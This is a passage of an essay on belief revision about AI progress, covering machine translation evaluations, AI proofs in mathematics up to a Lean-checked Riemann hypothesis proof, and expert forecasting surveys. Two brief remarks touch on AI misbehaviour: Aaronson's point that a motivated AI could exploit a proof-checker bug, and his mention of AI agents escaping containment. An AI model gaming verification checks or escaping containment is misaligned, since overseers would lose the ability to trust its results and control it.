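Human translators and the six strongest machines can both be compared with a system entered by Kanojia and colleagues, which selected from other machines' translations. The human translators beat it by 5.7 points on the passages they shared, and the six machines beat it by an average of 5.9 points on a larger set. If each document counts equally, the margins are 11.3 and 11.4. The two sets cover different passages and languages, so this comparison can't show who is better, but it suggests that any human lead is small.

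The choice of judge can matter more than such margins. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used an AI system to judge the same competition. The system ranked translations that people wrote from scratch 13th on average, and gave the best average rank to machine translations that people had edited.

### Progress without a moment to revise

Kim and colleagues found that human translations ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. If there was a point when machines overtook professional translators in these evaluations, it was probably around 2024. Even this is uncertain, because the languages and texts changed from year to year. There was also no event like Lee Sedol's resignation for people to react to.

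Meanwhile the test kept getting harder. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) subtitled the official 2024 report "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet". The 2025 subtitle was "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets", and the organizers used software to select difficult passages. For the 2026 test, WMT (2026) considered checking whether systems could reproduce slang and stretched-out words such as "yuhuuuuuu". Raising the difficulty is a legitimate way to design a test, but it means that a system can improve a great deal while its score stays the same.

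Sixty years after ALPAC, machine translation was good enough to serve as a starting point even for the references that researchers use to score translations automatically. WMT (2026) told participants in a related task that any references would be machine output that people had edited or software had selected.

Small improvements are easy to ignore one at a time. Yet a skeptic who sees a 10% chance that machines can translate as well as professionals should raise that estimate to more than 85% after ten independent pieces of evidence, each 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The card players who overreacted to weak evidence had to give a new estimate after every card, whereas hardly anyone asks users of Google Translate for one.

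Using the tool every day doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose an old system translates simple emails correctly 95% of the time and a much better one 99% of the time. Ten correct emails in a row are only about 1.5 times as likely with the better system. If the old system gets a difficult passage right 20% of the time and the new one 80%, a single success is four times as likely with the new one. Someone who translates only simple emails may therefore keep an outdated opinion without reasoning badly, while Rekimoto learned more in one night because he tried translating Hemingway.

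Many users also can't read the language they are translating into, so they can't tell when the machine has done well. They are more likely to hear about its mistakes, since errors like "asthma of the hip" make better stories than correct translations. Favorable opinions can be just as poorly informed. *Enterprise event pros favour AI translation over humans* (Tarre, 2026) reports that 66% of 205 event professionals rated AI translation and captioning above human interpreters. Wordly, which sells AI translation, published the survey, and people who organize multilingual events may not speak the languages involved.

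## Mathematics: from the Olympiad gold medals to the Riemann hypothesis

Every few months, mathematics had an event that forced people to reconsider, whereas machine translation had improved for decades without one. Between July 2025 and November 2026, AI went from solving high school contest problems to proving the Riemann hypothesis, and after almost every step a prominent doubter wrote down what AI still lacked. We can therefore check whether the stated shortcoming kept changing, and whether the same people kept changing it.

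### From contest problems to open problems

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world's best high school students attempt six hard problems. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five, enough for an unofficial gold medal. The mathematician Emily Riehl responded in Scientific American with *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, and the rest of the headline was that mathematicians weren't impressed.

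Riehl pointed out that such models often generate many solutions and submit the best one, which human contestants can't do. The Olympiad's president could not validate the companies' methods. Riehl said that AI still had to solve research problems, which are much harder and can take years instead of hours. She quoted Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had arrived at Cambridge with an Olympiad gold medal and been "in no position to help" the research mathematicians there. She also wanted AI systems to write proofs that a computer could check, so that nobody had to take them on trust.

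Other mathematicians were more impressed. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, few had expected such quick progress, and some who had dismissed the models as too error-prone now tried them. Ernest Ryu of UCLA worked with ChatGPT for about 12 hours over three days on a problem that had been open for 42 years. It kept giving him wrong proofs, but he saved the correct parts, fed them back, and proved a simplified version. He had the full result a few days later. In February 2026, models solved more than half of the ten research-level questions in First Proof. Still, nobody the magazine's reporter spoke to that spring thought AI would replace mathematicians.

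Doubters also had good reasons for caution. In 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the answers were already in print (Novaknown, *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read*, 2026). Of 32 AI solutions to Erdős problems that Terence Tao tracked, 14 turned out to be in earlier papers, so the auxiliary hypothesis that the model had found an old answer was true almost half the time.

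Two results in the spring of 2026 were harder to dismiss. Liam Price, an amateur, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of an Erdős problem that people had worked on for 60 years. The model found a proof less than a page long, using an approach that human mathematicians had not taken. OpenAI then announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model used ideas from algebraic number theory, a seemingly remote field, to show that the number can exceed the upper limit Erdős had proposed.

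Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) quotes one number theorist who thought the unit-distance proof showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas". But François Charton, who works at a company that builds AI for mathematics, told the magazine that theory building was "completely out of reach right now" and would remain so for some time. Theory building means inventing the concepts that a proof needs, as Andrew Wiles did to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Charton is an enthusiast, so he was not applying this standard just to dismiss AI's progress.

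*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, published in August 2026 on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, set the same standard. It called AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". It divided their successes into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques, and found no case in which AI had developed "a substantial new conceptual framework" to solve a problem. But it predicted that this would change "sooner rather than later".

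That month Anthropic also asked a research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann zeta function equals zero at infinitely many inputs, called its zeros, and the hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter lie on one line. Claude soon gave up on the hypothesis itself. But mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%. It did so after 650 failed ideas, with little human help beyond encouragement. In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard praised the result but saw "no pathway" from these approaches to the hypothesis.

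Maynard may have been right, since the proof that arrived three months later seems to use a different method. But anyone who took his remark to mean a proof was far away was badly misled, because an expert can know that one method won't work without knowing how soon someone will find one that does.

### Two Millennium problems

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, asks whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time. On September 8, OpenAI announced a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that the proof is 166 pages long and that the computing cost about $15 million or more.

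Credit for the proof is in dispute. It uses an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed and that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been pursuing with AI. Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own results at the same time. Tao (2026) called those results "a remarkable achievement" and wrote that events had forced the pair to publish far earlier than planned.

Four days later, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argued in *After Math* (2026) that AI had not really solved the problem. They wrote that OpenAI had an answer, but that a solution also requires a proof that mathematicians can understand and use.

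*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 377 more results in October, most of them from a single prompt. According to Novaknown, OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day over a sign error, and about 38 of 290 files in Lean, the proof-checking language, did not state the theorem claimed in the accompanying paper. In November, Buzzard noted that nobody had yet run basic checks on many of the files.

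In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing". But he thought that current AI could not have found it without an exceptional mathematician to guide it, and he doubted that the success would carry over to other fields.

| Date | What AI did | Who still had doubts | What they said was missing |
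|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Gold-medal score at the Olympiad | Emily Riehl | Research problems, and proofs a computer can check |
| May 2026 | Disproof of the unit-distance conjecture | François Charton | New theory |
| August 2026 | Large advance on the zeros of the Riemann function | Schneier on Security | A substantial new conceptual framework |
| September 2026 | Navier–Stokes, with an outside force | De Toffoli and Duede | A proof that people can understand and use |
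| October 2026 | 377 further results | Kevin Buzzard | Basic checks on many of the files |
| November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | Association for Human Mathematics | Human understanding and responsibility |
| November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | Marcus | Success without expert guidance, and outside mathematics |

Nobody in the table replaced their own test after AI had passed it, although the last column looks like a record of moving goalposts. AI met both of Riehl's demands within 16 months, and the later demand for understanding came from other people. The standard in a debate can therefore keep rising without any one person raising theirs. Reporters probably add to the effect, because after any result they can find an expert whose test AI has not yet passed.

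Even if no single doubter has to concede anything in such a debate, a reader who was unworried in 2025 for Riehl's reasons should have become more worried by the end of 2026, however good the newer objections are.

### What the Riemann proof consists of

Alpöge released the 17 million lines of Lean without a paper. He first said that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking and put the real figure at about 60,000, as Landymore reports. He also guessed that most of it was unnecessary.

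A referee checks an ordinary proof by following the argument, but Lean can confirm a proof that nobody understands. The danger is that the code proves something other than the advertised theorem, or exploits a bug. Eight days before the announcement, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-generated proof in Lean. The answers came within a day, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

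1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? The hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted the wording.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
3. Does it prove that exact statement? Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's and found them identical.
4. Is the proof valid, or does it rely on a bug? Several proof checkers, by different people and in different programming languages, accepted it.

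Andrew Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records his checks of all 175,187 files. The main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, so Claude had not added an assumption to make the proof easier. One independent checker went through the entire proof in less than 28 minutes.

These checks rule out most of the explanations that had discredited earlier announcements. Claude could not have picked a statement that was easy to prove, because other people had fixed the wording beforehand. There was also no published proof to copy. The nearest thing was a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that appeared the same day. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it.

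A bug that fools every checker is still conceivable. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that people had used past bugs to prove that 0 equals 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could probably exploit such a bug. But when he wrote, before the communities had finished their checks, he saw no sign of this and bet that the proof would stand.

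Alpöge described the main idea in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes at length. Mathematicians long ago proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, counts how many times a function vanishes at a point. This method has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers, because it would require something like differentiating them. Alpöge had a way to combine two ideas in a simplified setting. Claude then proposed imitating Stepanov's counting with an enormously long chain of theta lifts, a known construction that carries information from one family of functions to another. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

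Nobody knows yet whether Claude built new theory, as Charton and the August essay had demanded. Alpöge calls one of the ideas he started from "new and shocking". In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) wrote that on a very early look the proof seemed to use the full power of several modern theories, which would fit a gigantic combination of existing ideas as well as it would fit new theory. Marcus had heard of no new concepts, but two days after the release hardly anyone could have found them. So even someone who cares only about what AI can do has a reason to want people to understand this proof.

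### An old demand

The Association for Human Mathematics issued its statement on the day of the announcement, complaining that AI companies were bringing in "a new value system" that ranks technical validity above accountability, clarity and understanding. The group wrote that the Riemann hypothesis is valuable because it guided the development of large areas of mathematics, and that the new proof does not advance understanding in the same way.

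De Toffoli and Duede distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check without understanding it, from an intelligible one, which shows people why a theorem is true. The two used to come together, because no human could write a hugely complicated logical proof without first grasping the ideas behind it. They explain that the issue is coming up now because AI can produce a logical proof that isn't intelligible.

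Mathematicians don't think it's enough for a result to be intelligible either. In the 1990s, critics complained that William Thurston, a leading geometer, had published a major insight with proofs so incomplete that they blocked other people's work.

Mathematicians wanted proofs they could understand long before AI could prove anything interesting. An essay in Boston Review describes the dispute over the four-color theorem, which holds that four colors are enough to color any map without two neighboring regions matching. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 using 1,200 hours of computing time. Hardly anyone doubted the result, but the British mathematician Frank Bonsall objected that mathematicians could not reach "our own personal understanding" of a proof if part of it was "hidden away in a box". The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko thought that accepting the proof meant changing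 the concept of proof.

Thurston gave the classic statement of this view in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, writing that what mathematicians accomplish is "to advance human understanding of mathematics". Tao (2026) raised the same concern on September 3, five days before OpenAI's announcement, when he warned that a mostly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes might appear in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". Because the result did not yet exist, he could hardly have been inventing a standard to belittle it.

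The demand therefore easily passes the first of the three questions for sorting honest revisions from evasions. It does less well on the second, whether people hold humans to the same standard, although people did complain about human proofs that relied on computers. Tom Hales finished one such proof in 1998, of Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack equal spheres, and its referees gave up exhausted after years of trying to verify it.

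But the *Annals of Mathematics* published Hales's proof anyway, and mathematicians came to accept the four-color theorem too. David Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, thinks that acceptance was never much in doubt. By this precedent, mathematicians can regret learning so little from a proof and still count the theorem as proved. De Toffoli and Duede depart from the precedent when they deny that AI really solved Navier–Stokes.

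Elsewhere, De Toffoli and Duede give another reason to treat a machine's proof differently. They argue that a proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle they can check it themselves. Someone who accepts the Riemann proof has to trust Lean. This difference is real but modest, since anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check, and most mathematicians have to take the hardest human proofs in other fields on trust.

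Some machines have already met the demand. After reading Price's one-page proof, the Stanford mathematician Jared Lichtman said it belonged in "The Book", Erdős's imaginary collection of God's proofs. Ravi Vakil, also at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that a proof from a Google system was "very elegant, correct, beautifully written", and that it showed his team how to prove something more general.

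On the day of the Riemann announcement, Tao ranked three new results by how well people had digested them. First was a readable proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu with heavy AI assistance. Second was a Navier–Stokes proof that needs no outside force, which was readable in principle but still needed to be written up properly. The Riemann proof came last. AI has not made its hardest work readable, and three months of results are too few to tell whether it will.

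### Value and capability

Many reactions to the proofs of 2026 mix claims about capability with claims about value. The next result may refute the capability claim "AI cannot do this", but the value claim "This is not what mathematics is for" could be true even if AI could prove every theorem.

Bessis distinguishes them more clearly than most. He argues that mathematicians have always created value mainly by inventing concepts, but have rewarded each other for theorems. This worked because solving a famous conjecture almost always required a new idea. His own most original work was a pair of definitions in a paper he never published in a journal, but he became known for a theorem that one of those definitions helped him prove. In the spring of 2026, he wrote that AI has broken the link, so a theorem is no longer reliable evidence of a new concept. This is a claim about a proxy, and he made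 it before AI had solved any Millennium problem.

*After Math*, by contrast, turns the claim about value into one about capability. De Toffoli and Duede list "AI really did solve a problem in mathematics" as a false assumption. They mean that mathematicians have not yet received everything they want from a solution. But a reader who takes the words in their ordinary sense will conclude that AI failed at something, when it had settled a question no one else had been able to settle. Saying that AI "answered but did not explain" would have made the same point without that risk.

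In the middle of a passage about values, the Association for Human Mathematics also switches briefly to the question of correctness, doubting that anyone can be fully certain of the proof. Few long human proofs would meet that standard of certainty either. De Toffoli and Duede themselves describe ordinary published proofs as full of gaps and often "peppered with small mistakes".

Marcus starts by discussing capability but shifts to discussing value. He cautions against reading too much into the proof partly because it isn't elegant or obviously useful, and he quotes a journalist who points out that solving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract. This is a fair warning to investors, but it isn't evidence that the proof was easy, and nobody would hold those limitations against a human who had proved the same theorem.

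Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has said that mathematics, like chess and Go, is a closed system with rules, and that AI will far surpass people at it. He may be right about proving theorems, but mathematicians also choose which questions and concepts are worth having, and no final score measures how well they choose. Even if AI proves theorems better than we do, it does not follow that it will solve mathematics.

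Asking someone what they expect AI to do next year can show whether their objection is about value or capability. A person whose objection is purely about value can still predict that AI will prove another ten famous theorems. If they expect the successes to stop, they are making a claim about capability and should say where.

### Aaronson's shell game

A week after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Aaronson complained about a "neverending shell game" in which people respond to each new feat by saying that of course AI can do that and no one ever denied it, although they did. As he describes it, they then name something AI hasn't done yet that would change their whole worldview, but they keep the same worldview when AI does that too.

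Aaronson recalls that in 2006, even his most skeptical colleagues in computer science would have agreed that they should be alarmed by AI agents escaping containment and by machines solving major problems in mathematics, perhaps even Millennium problems. He presents his own view as the skeptical position of 2006, updated for what has happened since. His test is to imagine sending the news of recent weeks back 20 years. If people then would have seen it as the start of a runaway acceleration in AI, he argues, they should see it that way now and not revise their standard.

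This is a good test because it holds people to the standards they had before they knew the result. But Aaronson names no one who played the shell game, and none of the doubters in the table did. De Toffoli and Duede asked for the same thing in September and November. Some people surely do fit his description, and given what experiments have found about hindsight, many of them would sincerely believe they had never denied anything.

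The best reply draws on De Toffoli and Duede's account of the two kinds of proof. Anyone in 2006 who imagined a machine solving a Millennium problem would have assumed it could also explain the solution, because nobody had ever seen one ability without the other. They probably also assumed it could do most other intellectual work, and they saw no need to list these abilities as separate requirements. If a machine then proves the theorem but lacks some of these abilities, they can reasonably treat the proof as weaker evidence than they would have expected.

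A calculation shows the limits of that reply. Suppose someone in 2006 saw a 5% chance that AI would transform society within their lifetime, and thought a machine was 20 times as likely to solve a Millennium problem by 2026 if AI was going to transform society than if it wasn't. News of such a solution should raise their estimate to 51%. Suppose they also learn that the machine lacks several abilities they had taken for granted, and that such gaps are four times as likely if AI will not transform society. Their estimate should then fall to 21%. It is reasonable to take back some of the update, so "no backsies" is too strict. But their estimate should still be about four times the original, whereas the person in Aaronson's shell game returns to 5%.

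Aaronson goes too far in the other direction when he writes that there is no longer "any real uncertainty" that the rest of our lives will mostly revolve around AI. A few months of astonishing mathematical results are strong evidence of what AI can do in mathematics, but he and Marcus would disagree about how much they show about everything else.

Marcus compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's victory, which he describes as an amazing use of brute force that didn't generalize to much else. He points out that Claude relied on Lean, which can check whether a proof is correct, and on Mathlib, which contains more than two million lines of mathematics that hundreds or thousands of people wrote over several years. Medicine and business have no equivalent of either. He also says he predicted in 2024 that methods relying on this kind of checking would help mathematics more than other fields.

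Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, largely agrees about why AI succeeded but draws a far more alarming conclusion. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including, he thinks, improving AI. Their disagreement therefore depends on how much important work has a definite test. Progress in fields without such tests would be better evidence on that question than another theorem.

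Some evidence already counts against the comparison with Deep Blue. The proof needed a gifted mathematician, but Claude's August result and most of OpenAI's October results needed very little human help. Price used a commercial chatbot. Deep Blue could only play chess, but the same family of models that found the Riemann proof also runs Claude Code, the programming tool Sutherland used for his checks of it.

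## What AI researchers and forecasters predicted, and how far they revised

Hardly anyone who argued about chess or translation wrote down beforehand how likely a machine was to succeed. Since 2016, however, thousands of AI researchers have given dates and probabilities in repeated surveys, and since 2022 smaller groups of experts and practiced forecasters have predicted particular test scores. The dates for some of those predictions have passed, and in one project the same people answered the same question twice.

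### Four surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace has led four surveys of people who publish in the top AI conferences and journals. The surveys received responses from 352 researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023, and 1,580 in December 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the 2024 survey. The questions have stayed almost identical, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. In 2023 the team invited about 20,000 people, and 15% took part. That response rate could distort the results if people with strong views were more likely to answer. But the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the peer-reviewed account of that survey, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, found that most groups responded at similar rates.

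The main survey question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone uses them that way. Each respondent gives three points, such as the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The team fits a smooth curve to each person's points, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. That year was 2061 in the first survey, 2060 in the second and 2047 in the third, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

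The 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys was a moderate change in probability. The 2022 respondents gave a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060, and a straight line between those points implies about a 33% chance by 2047. The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance by 2047. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 would justify that change, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both released between the surveys.

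Researchers may also have learned something between 2016 and 2022, even though their forecast date moved by only one year. Someone who thinks the event has the same chance of happening every year should push the date back a year for each year that passes without it, since the date always lies the same distance ahead. To keep the date at about 2060 for six years, that person would have needed some evidence of faster progress.

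Researchers' forecasts for specific tasks changed much less in 2023. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, they moved 21 earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year. Distant dates have more room to move, but the difference may also mean that the year's events changed researchers' general impression of AI more than their view of what it could do next.

These results don't show that any individual changed their mind, because each survey reached a largely different set of people. Experts' dates also haven't always moved in the same direction. In a poll taken a few years before Grace's first survey, and reported in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the median expert gave even odds by 2040–2050. That poll asked different people about a less demanding milestone, but anyone who followed only the headlines would have seen the date move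 later and then earlier again. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that forecasts have shifted over the past five years from mid-century toward the near term, and that prediction markets and models based on computing power now point to the 2030s.

Researchers' forecasts for mathematics were far too late. In 2023 they expected AI to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the median answer in December 2024 was about 2054. Only about 250 people had answered each task question in 2023, so the later date could be noise, but the forecast clearly had not moved much earlier. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof 21 months after December 2024. Someone whose median was 2054, and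 who thought a solution equally likely every year, would have given a solution by then about a 4% chance.

### Tasks, occupations and formats

The same survey produced a very different date when it asked about jobs. In 2023, another randomly chosen group of researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. They gave even odds of this happening by 2116, down from 2164 a year earlier.

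The predicted date for machines being able to do every job is 69 years later than the date for their beating people at every task, and a gap of more than 60 years has appeared in each of the first three surveys. This is puzzling because an occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Respondents asked about occupations had first considered four specific ones, including surgeon and truck driver, which may have brought practical obstacles to mind. They may also have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, though they were instructed not to.

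The format of the answer also affects the forecast. Researchers who named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task put it 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and their answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years. The survey team averages the two results because nobody knows which format is more accurate.

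A skeptic can therefore accurately quote 2116, and an enthusiast 2047, from the same survey. Changes between surveys are more trustworthy than any single date, because the wording stays the same. Even the question format that produced later dates gave an estimate of 34 years, shorter than the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022.

### The 2022 tournament

Forecasts of AI test scores can be checked much sooner than forecasts for 2116. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters (people whose probability forecasts had proved accurate in past tournaments). The organizers hoped that participants would persuade one another. That mostly didn't happen, but the tournament recorded their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, the first to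 be resolved.

Four of them were about tests of AI. MATH has competition problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text. The fourth was about winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
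| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average of the four | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters were further off. Experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying these ratios would favor the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But all four resulted from the same improvement in language models, so the evidence is probably closer in strength to one question than to four.

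The superforecasters' tendency to expect little change made their forecasts more accurate on climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 0.01 million tons in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. Individual forecasters still failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and assuming the current trend would continue.

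The correlations between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, so these results don't help decide whose view of the distant future to trust. The test was limited, because many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI and the participants were too similar in accuracy for the scores to separate them well. But an enthusiast can't fairly dismiss a superforecaster's view of 2100 just because that person got the Olympiad result wrong.

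More questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Superforecasters put the chance that he will at 1%, and domain experts put it at 9%.

### Asking the same people twice

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people every month, so it can show whether individuals revise their forecasts. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. On most numerical questions, panelists give a median and a range, and they explain their reasoning in writing. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of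 the first three surveys.

In the summer of 2025, panelists predicted how much AI would affect society by 2040 by assigning probabilities to the levels of a ten-level scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The panel answered again between April 20 and May 11, 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters took part both times. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports each group's average expected level.

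| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Among participants, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% moved up by more than a level and 11% moved down by more than a level. One level is the distance from credit cards to electricity, so someone who went from 7.2 to 8.1 had changed their mind considerably but still counts among the 74%. Some of the larger moves in both directions are probably noise, since few people could reproduce their own spread of probabilities over ten levels nine months later.

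Even so, the experts' average forecast rose only slightly, from a 32% chance in the first round that AI would reach at least level 9 to 35% in the spring of 2026. Setting aside differences in who answered, evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.15 would produce that change. In those nine months, AI had gone from solving Olympiad problems to solving an Erdős problem that people had worked on for 60 years.

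That doesn't prove the panelists under-reacted. The question was about AI's effect on society, which depends on what companies and governments do with it, and someone can be impressed by a proof without expecting it to change many lives by 2040. Nobody had asked the panelists in 2025 how much such results would change their answers. They also answered four months before the Navier–Stokes proof and six months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

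The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and closed roughly half the gap between the two groups. Their most common choice for the most likely outcome changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" by the spring of 2026. The 2022 tournament had found that superforecasters underestimated AI progress, so one would hope to see them revise more than the experts.

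### A predicted share is not a probability

One of LEAP's early questions led to a dispute about what the answers meant. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and estimated what percentage of panelists would say at that time that each scenario best matched reality. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. Murphy and colleagues first reported these figures as the chances of rapid and slow progress.

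Critics pointed out that a share is different from a chance. Someone who is sure that a candidate will get 45% of the vote in a two-way race wouldn't give that candidate a 45% chance of winning. Similarly, a panelist who is certain that 23% of colleagues will pick the rapid scenario can give the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that all of them will. The researchers accepted the point and changed the paper to say that experts expect 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

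Another complaint was that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots in some homes can make coffee and load the dishwasher. Panelists who expected less had no slower scenario to choose, and calling this much progress "slow" may have raised everyone's forecasts. One of the researchers replied that "best matching" also covers outcomes slower than the slow scenario, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. If so, the panelists' forecasts differ partly because they disagree about what AI can already do.

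In 2026, panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a commercially available system had to outperform a professional in the top tenth at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The median expert gave an 80% chance, and 2050 as the median year if it happens.

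The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. A person who holds both median views would put the overall chance at 50% only by the late 2050s, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%.

### LEAP's forecasts against the results

LEAP's forecasts of test scores are easier to judge. FrontierMath is a set of problems that might each take a mathematics PhD student several days. In late 2025, LEAP asked about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The evaluation organization METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of software task it can complete with 80% success, measured by how many hours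 the task would take a human expert.

| Question | Median expert forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hardest problems | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% shortly after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps solve, a Millennium problem | 60% chance by 2040 | Navier–Stokes, September 2026 |

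The programming result is less dramatic than it looks because, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out, the set had only 15 problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% by solving five. Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025, but the problems on the site change over time, so scores on different sets aren't strictly comparable. FrontierMath is stronger evidence. Only 23% of the experts had given a median forecast of 90% or above for 2030.

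In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, compared these and other forecasts with the results. He found that almost everyone had expected too little, with superforecasters and the public furthest off, while the heads of AI companies had mostly been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they reached $100 billion by July. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, among the few who predicted the progress in mathematics, a forecast that Gary Marcus had called "pure fantasy".

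Todd includes his own mistakes. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but AI systems scored 40% a year earlier. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027, partly because he thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and finding something new. But he did well on time horizons, and he agreed with most forecasters that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or GDP.

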